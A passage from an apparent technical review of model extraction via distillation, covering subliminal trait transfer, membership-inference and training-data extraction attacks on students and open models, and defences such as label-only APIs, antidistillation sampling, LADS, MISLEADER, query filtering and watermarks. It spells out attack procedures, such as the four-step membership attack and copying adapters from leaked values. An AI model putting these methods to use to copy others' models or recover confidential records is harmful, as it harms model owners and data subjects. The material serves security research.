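A stronger teacher, which averaged five ResNet-56 networks, gave a similar result. Stanton and colleagues tried many ways of varying the training pictures, and the most faithful student agreed with the teacher on 86% of test pictures. They also distilled students from an unrelated teacher in the same way, a control that most extraction experiments lack. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did. Much of the agreement between student and teacher therefore came from both being good at the task.

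Students failed to match their teachers even on the pictures used for distillation, so lack of data was not the main problem. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79.0% of these pictures after 300 passes through the data and on 83.3% after 5,000.

A better starting point did solve the problem. Stanton and colleagues mixed the teacher's final weights $\theta_T$ with random weights $\theta_R$ and started the student from

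$$\theta_S=\lambda\,\theta_T+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_R$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the student still disagreed with the teacher on many training pictures. At 0.375 or above, agreement on those pictures was nearly 100%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights did not raise agreement on test pictures, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for unrelated random weights. This fits what Jagielski and colleagues found on Fashion-MNIST.

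An attacker who knows the public checkpoint behind a lightly fine-tuned oracle can start a copy from it. That checkpoint is still close to the oracle, so the copy may already be in the region from which training can reach the oracle. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the successful starting points contained part of the teacher's final weights, whereas a public base contains none of the changes made by fine-tuning. A published student could offer a similar head start if its developer built it from the teacher's own layers.

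Fidelity can still matter for accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong link on small datasets between how closely students agreed with the teacher and how much accuracy they gained from distillation, although none agreed with it fully. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, however, found that the most faithful students were not always the most accurate.

### Copying ChatGPT's style and its skills

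A student language model can imitate its teacher's writing without acquiring its knowledge. In 2023, several groups claimed that cheap open models trained on ChatGPT's answers nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations posted online.

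Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes did worse. The next table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31. The last column shows students trained on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions.

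| Base model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Narrow imitation closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one, while general imitation widened the gap.

The students matched ChatGPT's style much more closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The students also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone and its way of declining to write toxic text. Someone who had only the student could therefore learn a good deal about how ChatGPT formatted its answers and what it tended to refuse, but a wrong fact in the student's answer would be poor evidence that ChatGPT made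 the same mistake.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Gudibande and colleagues used only supervised training and simple data collection, and they acknowledged that better methods might do more. They also predicted that two groups with equally good base models could easily copy each other's style and behaviour.

More recent work shows that distillation can improve reasoning as well as style. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into five smaller ones from the Qwen and Gemma families. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a solution and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each step. All five students improved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils, after training on only 512 problems. Qwen3.5-2B improved the most, from 31.25% to 42.50%, while two others gained only 2.08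 points, or five more correct attempts out of 240 (30 questions with eight attempts each). Scores rose by 1.4 to 5.8 points on medical questions and by 0.6 to 2.7 points on programming.

The two studies differ too much to compare directly. Lu and colleagues started from much stronger base models and had the teacher's full probabilities. They also showed the teacher the reference solutions, which may account for part of the gain. Higher scores also don't measure how closely a student matches its teacher.

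### Learning a teacher's traits from unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from its teacher through data that has no apparent connection with it, and named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

1. Instruct a model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
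2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the copy what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the copy names cats much more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

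They also demonstrated it on handwritten digits, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) reproduced the experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. A small network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did. It is trained only on pictures of random noise, to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Afterwards, the student's digit outputs were right 55% of the time on average over 100 runs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

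Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why this can happen when the starting weights are the same. Suppose that training moves the teacher from the shared starting weights $\theta_0$ by a small step $\delta$. The student then takes one gradient step to bring its outputs on some input closer to the teacher's. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs have changed by about $J\delta$, so for a squared-error loss the student's step is $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a positive learning rate. Its overlap with the teacher's step is

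$$\delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\geq 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If $\delta$ was a gradient step on some task, a small enough student step usually improves the student on that task too, and to first order can't make it worse.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Its public output is $a+b$, and its hidden trait is $a$. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (2, 0). The student is then trained only to match the teacher's public output of 2. A gradient step with $\eta=0.5$ changes both weights equally and takes the student to (1, 1), so it matches the public output and its trait rises to 1, half the teacher's value. If the student starts at (0, 4) instead, its public output is 4, and the same kind of step takes it to (−1, 3).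 The outputs match again, but the trait has moved from 0 to −1, away from the teacher's 2.

The theorem covers only the first step. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that moves further from the starting point gives the student a clearer signal at first, but over many steps the student may recover a smaller share of the change. Kitkana and Arora measured a whole training run and found that the student's updates also helped with digit recognition on 78% of steps, although the average cosine between the student's gradient and the digit-recognition gradient was only 0.0075. For comparison, two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in size. When they removed the shared component from each update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

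### When the base models differ

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A preference for cats changes the random-looking numbers a model generates in a way specific to that model's weights, so only a student with the same structure can learn the preference from them.

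A larger set of experiments shows that some transfer does occur between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small language models whose random starting weights, pretraining data and size they could vary separately. They trained students on numbers generated by a biased teacher and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median gain in probability in those cases.

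| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different random start and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

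All of these effects were statistically significant, so a shared base is not necessary. But a shared base made the effect much stronger, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a shared base no longer gave a consistent advantage.

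Researchers also disagree about what kind of training is needed for transfer. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank of the student's LoRA adapter increased, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models, and none with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so it is hard to predict when transfer will occur.

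Removing all mention of a trait from the training text doesn't guarantee that the trait stays private when a public student shares a base with a private teacher. The attacker has both the base and the student, and can look at what changed between them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured the constant shift in each student's internal activations and compared it with the shift that its teacher's hidden prompt causes in the base model. Across 30 students, the cosine between the two shifts averaged 0.63, and the students moved 26% of the way along their teachers' direction. After centring, each student's shift was closer to its own teacher's than to those of the other two candidates.

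So an attacker with a short list of possible prompts might be able to identify the right one. Recovering an unknown prompt would be harder, and so would finding a trait that nobody thought to test for. Most of these experiments look for a favourite animal that the researchers chose. A real teacher differs from its base in many ways, and the experiments don't show how many of those differences an outsider could infer from a student.

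### Whose training data leaks?

Distillation involves the teacher's training data, the prompts and other records the developer chooses for distillation, and any data used to pretrain the student. A test that finds one of these in a student may reveal nothing about the others.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) designed membership-inference attacks on both the teacher's and the student's training sets, and found that distillation alone gives limited privacy in several domains. The student never sees the teacher's training data, but it can still reveal information about that data because a training example also influences the teacher's answers to other inputs, and the student learns from those answers. The attacks can succeed without anyone querying the model on the example itself. They worked best when the two training sets were similar, or when the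 attacker had been able to insert data into the teacher's set.

#### Recovering training data from open weights

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered text from post-training data, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant and often keep secret. This data contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and in most models these markers first appear in post-training. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, an open model writes a question like those it saw in training, followed by an answer.

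The researchers generated a million such samples from OLMo 2 13B and compared them with the 939,000 examples in its published fine-tuning set. Few matched word for word. In one pair, the model had reproduced an arithmetic question and its explanation but changed several of the multiple-choice options, which lowered the text-matching score to 0.70. An embedding model, which compares meaning, scored the pair at 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that text matching misses at least nine tenths of the data that an attacker can extract. However, they set the threshold for a match in meaning by judgement, and some exercises may match only because they were written from a common template. They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning reproduced questions verbatim, which is harder to explain by a shared template.

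They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted samples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 50.9% | 49.7% |

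The extracted data was almost as useful as the original, except for following instructions, even though it contained only about 850 million tokens instead of 1.3 billion. A similar experiment with reinforcement learning recovered most of the original performance on four mathematics benchmarks. (In both cases, the researchers first used another model, Gemini 2.5, to filter the samples.)

The data in these tests came from the open model's own training. Barbero and colleagues suggest that any distillation may pass on some of the teacher's training data, because teachers recite it in their answers. This is plausible, but they measured the new models' skills, so the experiment doesn't show whether those models would reveal the original records. Applying the method to a public student would mainly recover its post-training data. If that data included the private teacher's answers, the attacker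 would get samples of the teacher's behaviour, possibly with some of the teacher's training data mixed in.

#### Detecting records used in distillation

In *Leaky Students*, the sensitive records are the ones the developer shows the teacher during distillation. For example, a hospital might give the teacher a case description and a doctor's confidential notes, but give the student only the description. The teacher's probabilities then depend on the notes, and the student learns from those probabilities.

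The attacker already has a complete record, consisting of a problem and its reference answer, and wants to know whether the developer used it. They also know the student's base, the teacher and the training settings. The attack has four steps:

1. Train eight reference models in the same way as the student, on similar data that excludes the record.
2. Have the student write eight solutions, with the problem and the reference answer as input.
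3. At each token, take the student's log-probability and subtract the highest log-probability among the reference models. Call the result $d$.
4. Average $d$ over all the tokens, but give negative values only 4% of their weight.

A high average suggests that the student trained on the record, because the student's probabilities are higher than those of every model that did not. In one of the mathematics tests, only 7% of tokens had a positive $d$, so simpler averages missed the signal.

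Lu and colleagues tested their attack on 15 students across five models and three subjects, with 512 members and 512 non-members each. Its mean AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack found between 21% and 74% of members, or 47% on average. That is accurate enough to test one suspected record, but it would not work well for searching a large collection. If 100 of 100,000 candidates were members, the attack would correctly flag about 47 members and wrongly flag about 1,000 non-members.

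Knowing the base helped only as a starting point for training the reference models. For one mathematics student, comparing it with the untrained base gave an AUC of 0.513, barely better than guessing, while comparing it with the average of the trained reference models gave 0.853. A comparison with the base can't separate changes caused by a particular record from those caused by training on similar ones.

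Each mathematics student trained on its 512 problems about eight times, and each medical student trained on its 16,384 records four times. A student trained once on millions of records would probably leak less about each one. The results also concern the developer's distillation records, and don't show that a student reveals the data its teacher was trained on before distillation.

| Test | Model that the attacker examines | Data exposed |
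|---|---|---|
| Membership attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, 2023 | Distilled student | Teacher's own training set and the distillation set |
| Text extraction by Barbero and colleagues | Open model, without a teacher in the main test | That model's own post-training data |
| Membership attack by Lu and colleagues | Distilled student | Records shown to the teacher during distillation |

### What a public student offers beyond querying the teacher

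If the developer used only the teacher's outputs, everything the student contains about the teacher was already in those outputs. An attacker with the same outputs would learn at least as much, without the errors the student adds. A public student is still useful because attackers often can't obtain those outputs.

A public student may hold traces of its teacher's full probabilities, which an owner can use when distilling their own model but which commercial APIs no longer return. These probabilities contain information that doesn't appear in the text. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with full probabilities, students acquired a preference for bears from text that didn't mention them. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. When the loss covered only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, excluding animal names from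 the loss greatly weakened the effect. Much of the preference had therefore been passed on through the probabilities of words that the text never used.

A downloaded student also lets the attacker see its token probabilities and run as many queries as they can afford, without a provider watching. In *Leaky Students*, the mean AUC was 0.875 with token probabilities. An attacker limited to text got 0.75 and needed between about 4,000 and 8,000 scoring queries per record, which would be expensive and conspicuous on a commercial service. Barbero and colleagues' extraction method requires control over the markers in the prompt, which providers of closed models normally keep for themselves.

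Low fidelity limits what a student reveals about its teacher. In the CIFAR-100 tests, even students trained under ideal conditions gave a different answer from their teachers on at least one in seven test images. A published student may also be much smaller than its teacher, and the attacker did not choose the inputs used to train it. The teacher may not make the same mistakes as the student. An attacker can therefore compare the student with its base model and with students of other teachers to find behaviours that seem to come from this teacher, then check for them in the teacher itself.

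The attacker then uses the student mainly to choose queries. In He and colleagues' experiments, misspelled texts that fooled a copy of a BERT classifier often fooled the classifier itself. An attacker with a public student of similar quality could try thousands of texts on it for free, send the hundred most promising to the teacher, and expect dozens of them to work. This is much less useful for copying the teacher's knowledge, because the student can't supply correct answers it never learned, and the attacker has to get those from the teacher one query at a time.

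## Which defences work when the starting checkpoint is public?

An owner who builds on a public checkpoint can't withdraw it, but they can still decide what else to publish, what the API returns and which queries it answers, and they can search for copies afterwards. In the BERT experiments and a new study of LoRA adapters, the attacker started from the same checkpoint as the oracle, so these studies test defences under the conditions this section covers. The other studies don't consider such an attacker separately, and their defences may work less well against one than the reported results suggest.

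### Hiding or changing what is public

The simplest defence is not to name the base. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but customers then can't check the model for flaws already known in the base. The protection is limited, because the fingerprinting methods described earlier identify a frozen image encoder from a few hundred answers and most language-model bases from a few thousand. Even if the base stays secret, this may hinder the attacker little. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, starting from the same size of BERT as the oracle improved results by only about two points on average, and the unrelated XLNet-large did better than the right base. Secrecy matters more if the attacker wants inputs that fool the oracle, and perhaps also if the oracle is an adapter on a frozen image model.

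Retraining more of the base prevents exact recovery of a private output layer, because the attacker no longer knows the features that enter it. It also makes a product built on BERT much more accurate, but a face model lost 2.9 points of accuracy when Wang, Yao and colleagues forced its features away from those of its base. However, retraining does little to stop an attacker from imitating the model's behaviour. Krishna and colleagues retrained all the weights of the models they then copied, and a copy that started from BERT still came within two points of the original on SST2.

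A company that distils its private model for release can keep the teacher's layers out of the student by initialising the student with random weights. For DistilBERT, this would have lowered its GLUE score by 3.69 points. The student would still reproduce some of the teacher's behaviour. There is no comparable compromise for fine-tunes of an unreleased base, because even one fine-tune contains most of the base's weights, exactly or approximately. The owner can only withhold the fine-tunes, which leaves outside researchers with no version of the model to study.

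### Adapters that leak during training

An adapter can leak during training, before its owner sells any answers from it. Providers often train adapters on someone else's confidential examples, using cryptographic protocols that hide the examples from the provider. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined three of these protocols, SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning. At every training step, all three show the data owner either the model's hidden vectors or its logits for the data owner's own texts. The base is the public model RoBERTa-large, and the data owner also knows the adapter's shape and position.

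The data owner can therefore take the public base, add an adapter of the same shape, and adjust it until it produces the values the protocol revealed. A passive attacker uses only the 32 training examples in a batch, while an active attacker also queries 512 public sentences. The table shows how often the copied adapter agreed with the provider's final one when the attacker used a single training step. The first column of results is for a model the data owner trained on their own 16 labelled examples per class, with no leaked values.

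| Task | Data owner's own model | Hidden vectors, passive (SAP) | Logits, passive (PrivTuner) | Logits, active (PrivTuner) | Logits, active (SecP-Tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 94.7% |
| AG News (topics) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% | 93.9% |
| RTE (implication) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% | 82.9% |

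(For SecP-Tuning, whose final adapter was different, the data owner's own model agreed slightly less often, on 72.0% to 90.2% of inputs.)

The data owner's own model already agreed with the provider's on about 90% of inputs for three of the tasks, so 99.2% agreement is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Still, using the hidden vectors removed over 90% of the remaining disagreement on SST-2. Logits barely helped the passive attacker on AG News, and on RTE the copied adapter agreed with the provider's model less often than the data owner's own model did.

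Comparing the number of unknown parameters with the number of values the data owner sees helps to explain the difference. The rank-4 adapter on 16 matrices, each 1,024 by 1,024, has 131,072 parameters. If the data owner sees a hidden vector for every token, 32 sentences of 17 tokens provide about 557,000 values, whereas the logits for the same sentences provide 64.

VeilTune hides every value that depends on the adapter. The provider and the data owner split each number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, such as 912 and −907 for the number 5, and each computes on its own shares. Multiplying by the public base weights requires no communication, but functions such as softmax require many messages. The data owner can run the early layers alone because they have no adapter. The protocol discards training steps ruined by numerical errors, without either party learning which ones.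 It discarded about 10% of steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp. Only the provider sees the finished adapter.

Accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training, but the protocol is slow and transfers a lot of data. Training on 32 SST-2 sentences took 2.5 hours on a fast local network or 27.7 hours on a slower one, with 3.9 terabytes of communication per party. Training on 32 Yelp reviews required 20.5 terabytes. The security proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that a third party, which colludes with neither, supplies random numbers in advance. VeilTune protects only the training, so once the provider offers the finished model through an API, the data owner can query it like any other customer.

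### Returning labels only

After Carlini and colleagues' attack on final layers, OpenAI and Google limited what their APIs return. The strictest limit for a classifier is to return only the top label. This prevents exact recovery of a private output layer, but Krishna and colleagues found that it barely affected their copies of BERT and concluded that hiding the probabilities "is not a viable defense strategy". The Wikipedia copy's agreement with the oracle fell from 94.9% to 94.2% on SST2 and from 82.2% to 80.9% on MNLI. It rose from 72.5% to 73.0% on BoolQ.

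That conclusion may not extend beyond tasks with two or three classes, where a label contains much of the information in the scores. With 200 bird species, Atli and colleagues' copy lost about two thirds of its accuracy when it learned from labels alone. A StolenLoRA copy, which shared the oracle's base and learned from generated pictures of birds, lost much less. The protection from hiding the scores therefore depends on the number of classes and on how well the attacker's pictures suit the task.

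### Probabilities that make poor training data

Savani and colleagues proposed a subtler approach for language models in 2025, called antidistillation sampling. The provider keeps a small hidden "proxy" student and uses it to estimate which tokens would do the most harm to a model trained on them. It then makes those tokens somewhat more likely. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapted the method to classifiers:

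1. Find the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights increases its error fastest. Make two fixed copies of the proxy, one moved by a small step $\varepsilon$ in that direction (the worse copy) and one moved the opposite way (the better copy).
2. For each query $x$ and class $y$, compare the two copies' log-probabilities:

$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{better}}(y\mid x)}{2\varepsilon}$$

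3. Add $\lambda\Delta(y\mid x)$ to the oracle's own log-probability for each class and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The method makes classes that the worse copy favours more likely in the answer, and a larger $\lambda$ increases this shift. Applied directly to CIFAR-100 with $\lambda=0.5$, it lowered the accuracy of the owner's oracle by 12.2 points and that of the attacker's student by only 5.9. The shift does not depend on how confident the oracle is, so it changes the top label wherever two classes were close.

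ADS-C limits the push separately for each input so that the top label never changes. In an invented example with two classes, "dog" leads "ship" by 2 units of log-probability, and each unit of $\lambda$ cuts that lead by 5. At $\lambda=0.5$, "ship" would overtake "dog", so ADS-C stops at $\lambda=0.39$, where the lead is 0.05, the minimum Ullah and Khojasteh chose. The table shows student accuracy at the strongest setting in their main comparison.

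| Dataset | Trained on undefended probabilities | Trained on defended probabilities | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 34.5% | not reported |

The defence is harmless only to customers who ignore the probabilities, although Ullah and Khojasteh describe it as entirely harmless to users. In the invented example, the reported probability of a dog falls from 88% to 51%. A customer who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would be sending many to which the oracle had originally assigned a high probability.

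The last column shows a more serious problem for the defence. An attacker who discards the probabilities and keeps the labels does as well as they would without the defence. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that the defence reverses the incentive to train on probabilities, but in these tests the undefended probabilities were hardly better than labels. A provider could get the same protection by returning only labels, without misleading anyone.

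They also tried a version that leaves the push unlimited on a random tenth of inputs, so that some labels change. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the label-trained student's accuracy to 38.5%, but it also lowered the oracle's by 6.4 points. Making the labels harder to learn from thus lowered the owner's accuracy nearly as much as the attacker's.

Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker, since the same input always receives the same push. Ullah and Khojasteh leave to future work any test of attackers who try to estimate the push and subtract it. In their training settings, they mention pretraining only for the Tiny-ImageNet oracle, not for any student. An attacker who starts from the oracle's base would need less information from each answer, and copies of BERT models learned almost as well from labels as from probabilities.

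### Answers that repeat across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) addresses distillers who spread their queries over many accounts. Its method, LADS, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random numbers used to pick each token. Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers. With LADS, the provider sorts questions into groups by meaning, and the random numbers depend on the group and on how many questions from it the account has already asked.

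Someone who asks the same question twice from one account gets two independent answers, as usual. But if two accounts each ask their first question in the same group, both requests use the same random numbers, so nearly identical questions get nearly identical answers. In the simplest case, 50 accounts that each collect 1,000 answers get 1,000 different answers in total instead of 50,000. Diao and colleagues prove a bound on the student's error that shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so the bound is about seven times larger with 1,000 answers than with 50,000.

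They tested LADS on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval), with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher and smaller pretrained models as students.

| Benchmark and student | Before distillation | After ordinary answers | After LADS answers | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
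| MATH, Llama 3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

(The text of the paper gives remaining gains of 11.2 and 35.1 points on GSM8K, but the scores in its table imply 19.1 and 36.4.)

The students kept more than half of the gain in every test, so LADS weakens distillation without preventing it. Its effect also depends on grouping queries well. In a test with image generators, the researchers varied both the share of queries sorted into the right group and the share of the randomness that accounts had in common. With both at 70%, the defence barely worsened the student's images, raising their FID (a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better) from 8.50 to 9.20. With both at 90%, the FID rose to 21.09.

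An ordinary customer with one account gets answers of the same quality and variety as before. Research groups that test a model from many accounts would see less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access. The method has less effect on a distiller whose questions cover many subjects, because fewer of the questions fall into the same group. It also relies on keeping the grouping secret. The tests included random grouping errors but no attacker who deliberately exploits the grouping.

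None of the students started from the teacher's base model. LADS in effect reduces the number of useful answers, so it should hinder a student less if the student already has most of the teacher's abilities.

### Serving a different model

The owner can also replace the oracle behind the API. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, train three models of different designs to imitate the oracle and return the average of their probabilities. Training alternates between a simulated attacker's copy $f_s$, which learns to match the defence model $d$, and $d$ itself, which minimises

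$$L\big(f_t(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,L\big(f_s(\tilde{x}),d(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $L$ measures disagreement. The first term keeps $d$ close to the original oracle $f_t$ on ordinary pictures $x$. The second rewards $d$ for disagreeing with the copy on altered pictures $\tilde{x}$, which are cropped, recoloured or distorted. These results are for a copy built on ResNet18, by an attacker who generated the query pictures artificially:

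| Dataset | From probabilities, undefended | From probabilities, defended | From labels, undefended | From labels, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 40.7% | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 15.3% | 72.6% | 55.8% |

Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 disappears if the attacker uses labels, but MISLEADER still gives some protection, unlike ADS-C. Customers don't lose accuracy. The three models together scored higher than the original oracle on both CIFAR-10 (95.5% vs 94.9%) and CIFAR-100 (78.2% vs 76.7%). However, the provider has to train three more models and run all of them for every query.

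These attackers rely on artificial queries, which makes them weaker than an attacker with a good pretrained network and real pictures. The attack on probabilities used 20 million queries against CIFAR-10, whereas Atli and colleagues made good copies from pretrained networks with 100,000 photographs. Cheng and colleagues' main experiments vary the copy's architecture but not its pretraining, and they leave tests against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

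MISLEADER could have another benefit when the oracle's base is public. If its three replacement models don't start from the public weights, the model behind the API no longer contains the public encoder, and the base would help the attacker no more than any other pretrained network. This is an inference from the design and would need testing, especially since copies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did best when they shared the architecture of the model they were copying.

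Two defences described earlier were tested against an attacker who had the right base model: switching randomly between two LoRA adapters, and *Gecko*'s use of features from every level of the encoder. Both made copying harder but did not prevent it.

### Refusing suspicious queries

A provider might hope to recognise the nonsense queries that attackers sent in Krishna and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish real task inputs from the Wikipedia-based queries, using the oracle's logits and last-layer features. When the classifier flags a query, the API returns a random answer, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

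| Task | Wikipedia queries | Random words | Real inputs with words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| SQuAD | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on test sets of real and fake inputs. The only fake inputs in its training data were the Wikipedia ones. It generalised well to random words and less well to shuffled MNLI sentences.

An accuracy of 99.3% is less useful when attacks are rare. Suppose one query in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier is wrong on 0.7% of attack queries and 0.7% of honest ones. In a million queries, it would catch 993 of the 1,000 attack queries but also flag about 7,000 honest ones. About seven in eight flagged queries would come from honest customers, who would receive random answers.

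The classifier also can't stop an attacker who has real inputs, and Krishna and colleagues recommend it only for tasks where these are hard to collect. Atli and colleagues' filter for image queries, described earlier, likewise couldn't stop attackers who had suitable pictures. Krishna and colleagues also expect that an attacker could find nonsense inputs that pass the classifier. The attacker's public base model makes this more plausible, because its features approximate those the classifier uses.

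A variant needs no separate classifier because the oracle itself rejects queries it classifies as unanswerable. Krishna and colleagues trained an oracle on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions with no answer in the paragraph. It classified 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries as unanswerable. On real answerable questions, the oracle scored 82.1 F1. The copy trained on random-word queries scored only 26.6, but the copy trained on Wikipedia queries scored 67.6. The attacker can also see which queries the oracle rejected and adjust the training data.

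In October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Even if that figure is accurate, cutting the data by 90% doesn't necessarily make the copy 90% worse. Krishna and colleagues' BERT experiments give a rough idea of how much such a cut affects a copy, because they included copies trained on a tenth of the usual number of Wikipedia queries.

| Task | Full number of queries | One tenth |
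|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| MNLI | 77.8% | 68.0% |
| SQuAD | 86.1 F1 | 72.4 F1 |

On SST2, BERT needed so little data from the oracle that removing nine tenths of the oracle's answers lowered the attacker's score by less than two points. The drop was much larger on the other two tasks. Copying the reasoning of a current chatbot is a very different task, so we can't predict the effect of Anthropic's methods from these results. The results do suggest that limiting the attacker's data protects best where the public base model is weakest.

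### Detecting a copy afterwards

A provider can also mark its answers so that it can later recognise a copy. Krishna and colleagues tested a watermark in which the provider deliberately answers 0.1% of queries wrongly and records those queries and answers. That is about 390 wrong answers in the MNLI attack and 88 in the SQuAD attack. If a suspected copy gives the same wrong answers to the same queries, it probably learned them from the oracle.

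An MNLI copy trained without the watermark gave the planted answer to 2.8% of the marked queries. A copy trained on watermarked answers gave it to 52.8% after three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten. The watermark barely reduced the copy's accuracy, from 77.8% to 77.3% after three passes and 76.8% after ten. The watermark was no weaker when the victim model returned only labels. On SQuAD, though, the copy reproduced only 5.7% of the planted answers exactly after three passes, compared with 74.7% after ten, and the attacker decides how long to train.

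A watermark can expose a copy even when the attacker starts from the same public checkpoint as the provider. In this experiment, the oracle and the copies all started from BERT-large. But the watermark doesn't stop the copying, and honest customers also receive some of the wrong answers it relies on. The provider can check a copy only if the attacker lets others query it, and Krishna and colleagues point out that further training could remove the watermark.

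Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, study watermarks for generated text that don't require wrong answers. A secret key controls the random choices between tokens in a way that leaves each token's overall probability unchanged. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic uses watermarks in text from Claude models released since August 2026. A student trained on such text picks up a faint trace of the key, which their method looks for in the student's own writing:

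1. Collect text from the suspected model. Have the teacher generate text with the real key and with many decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
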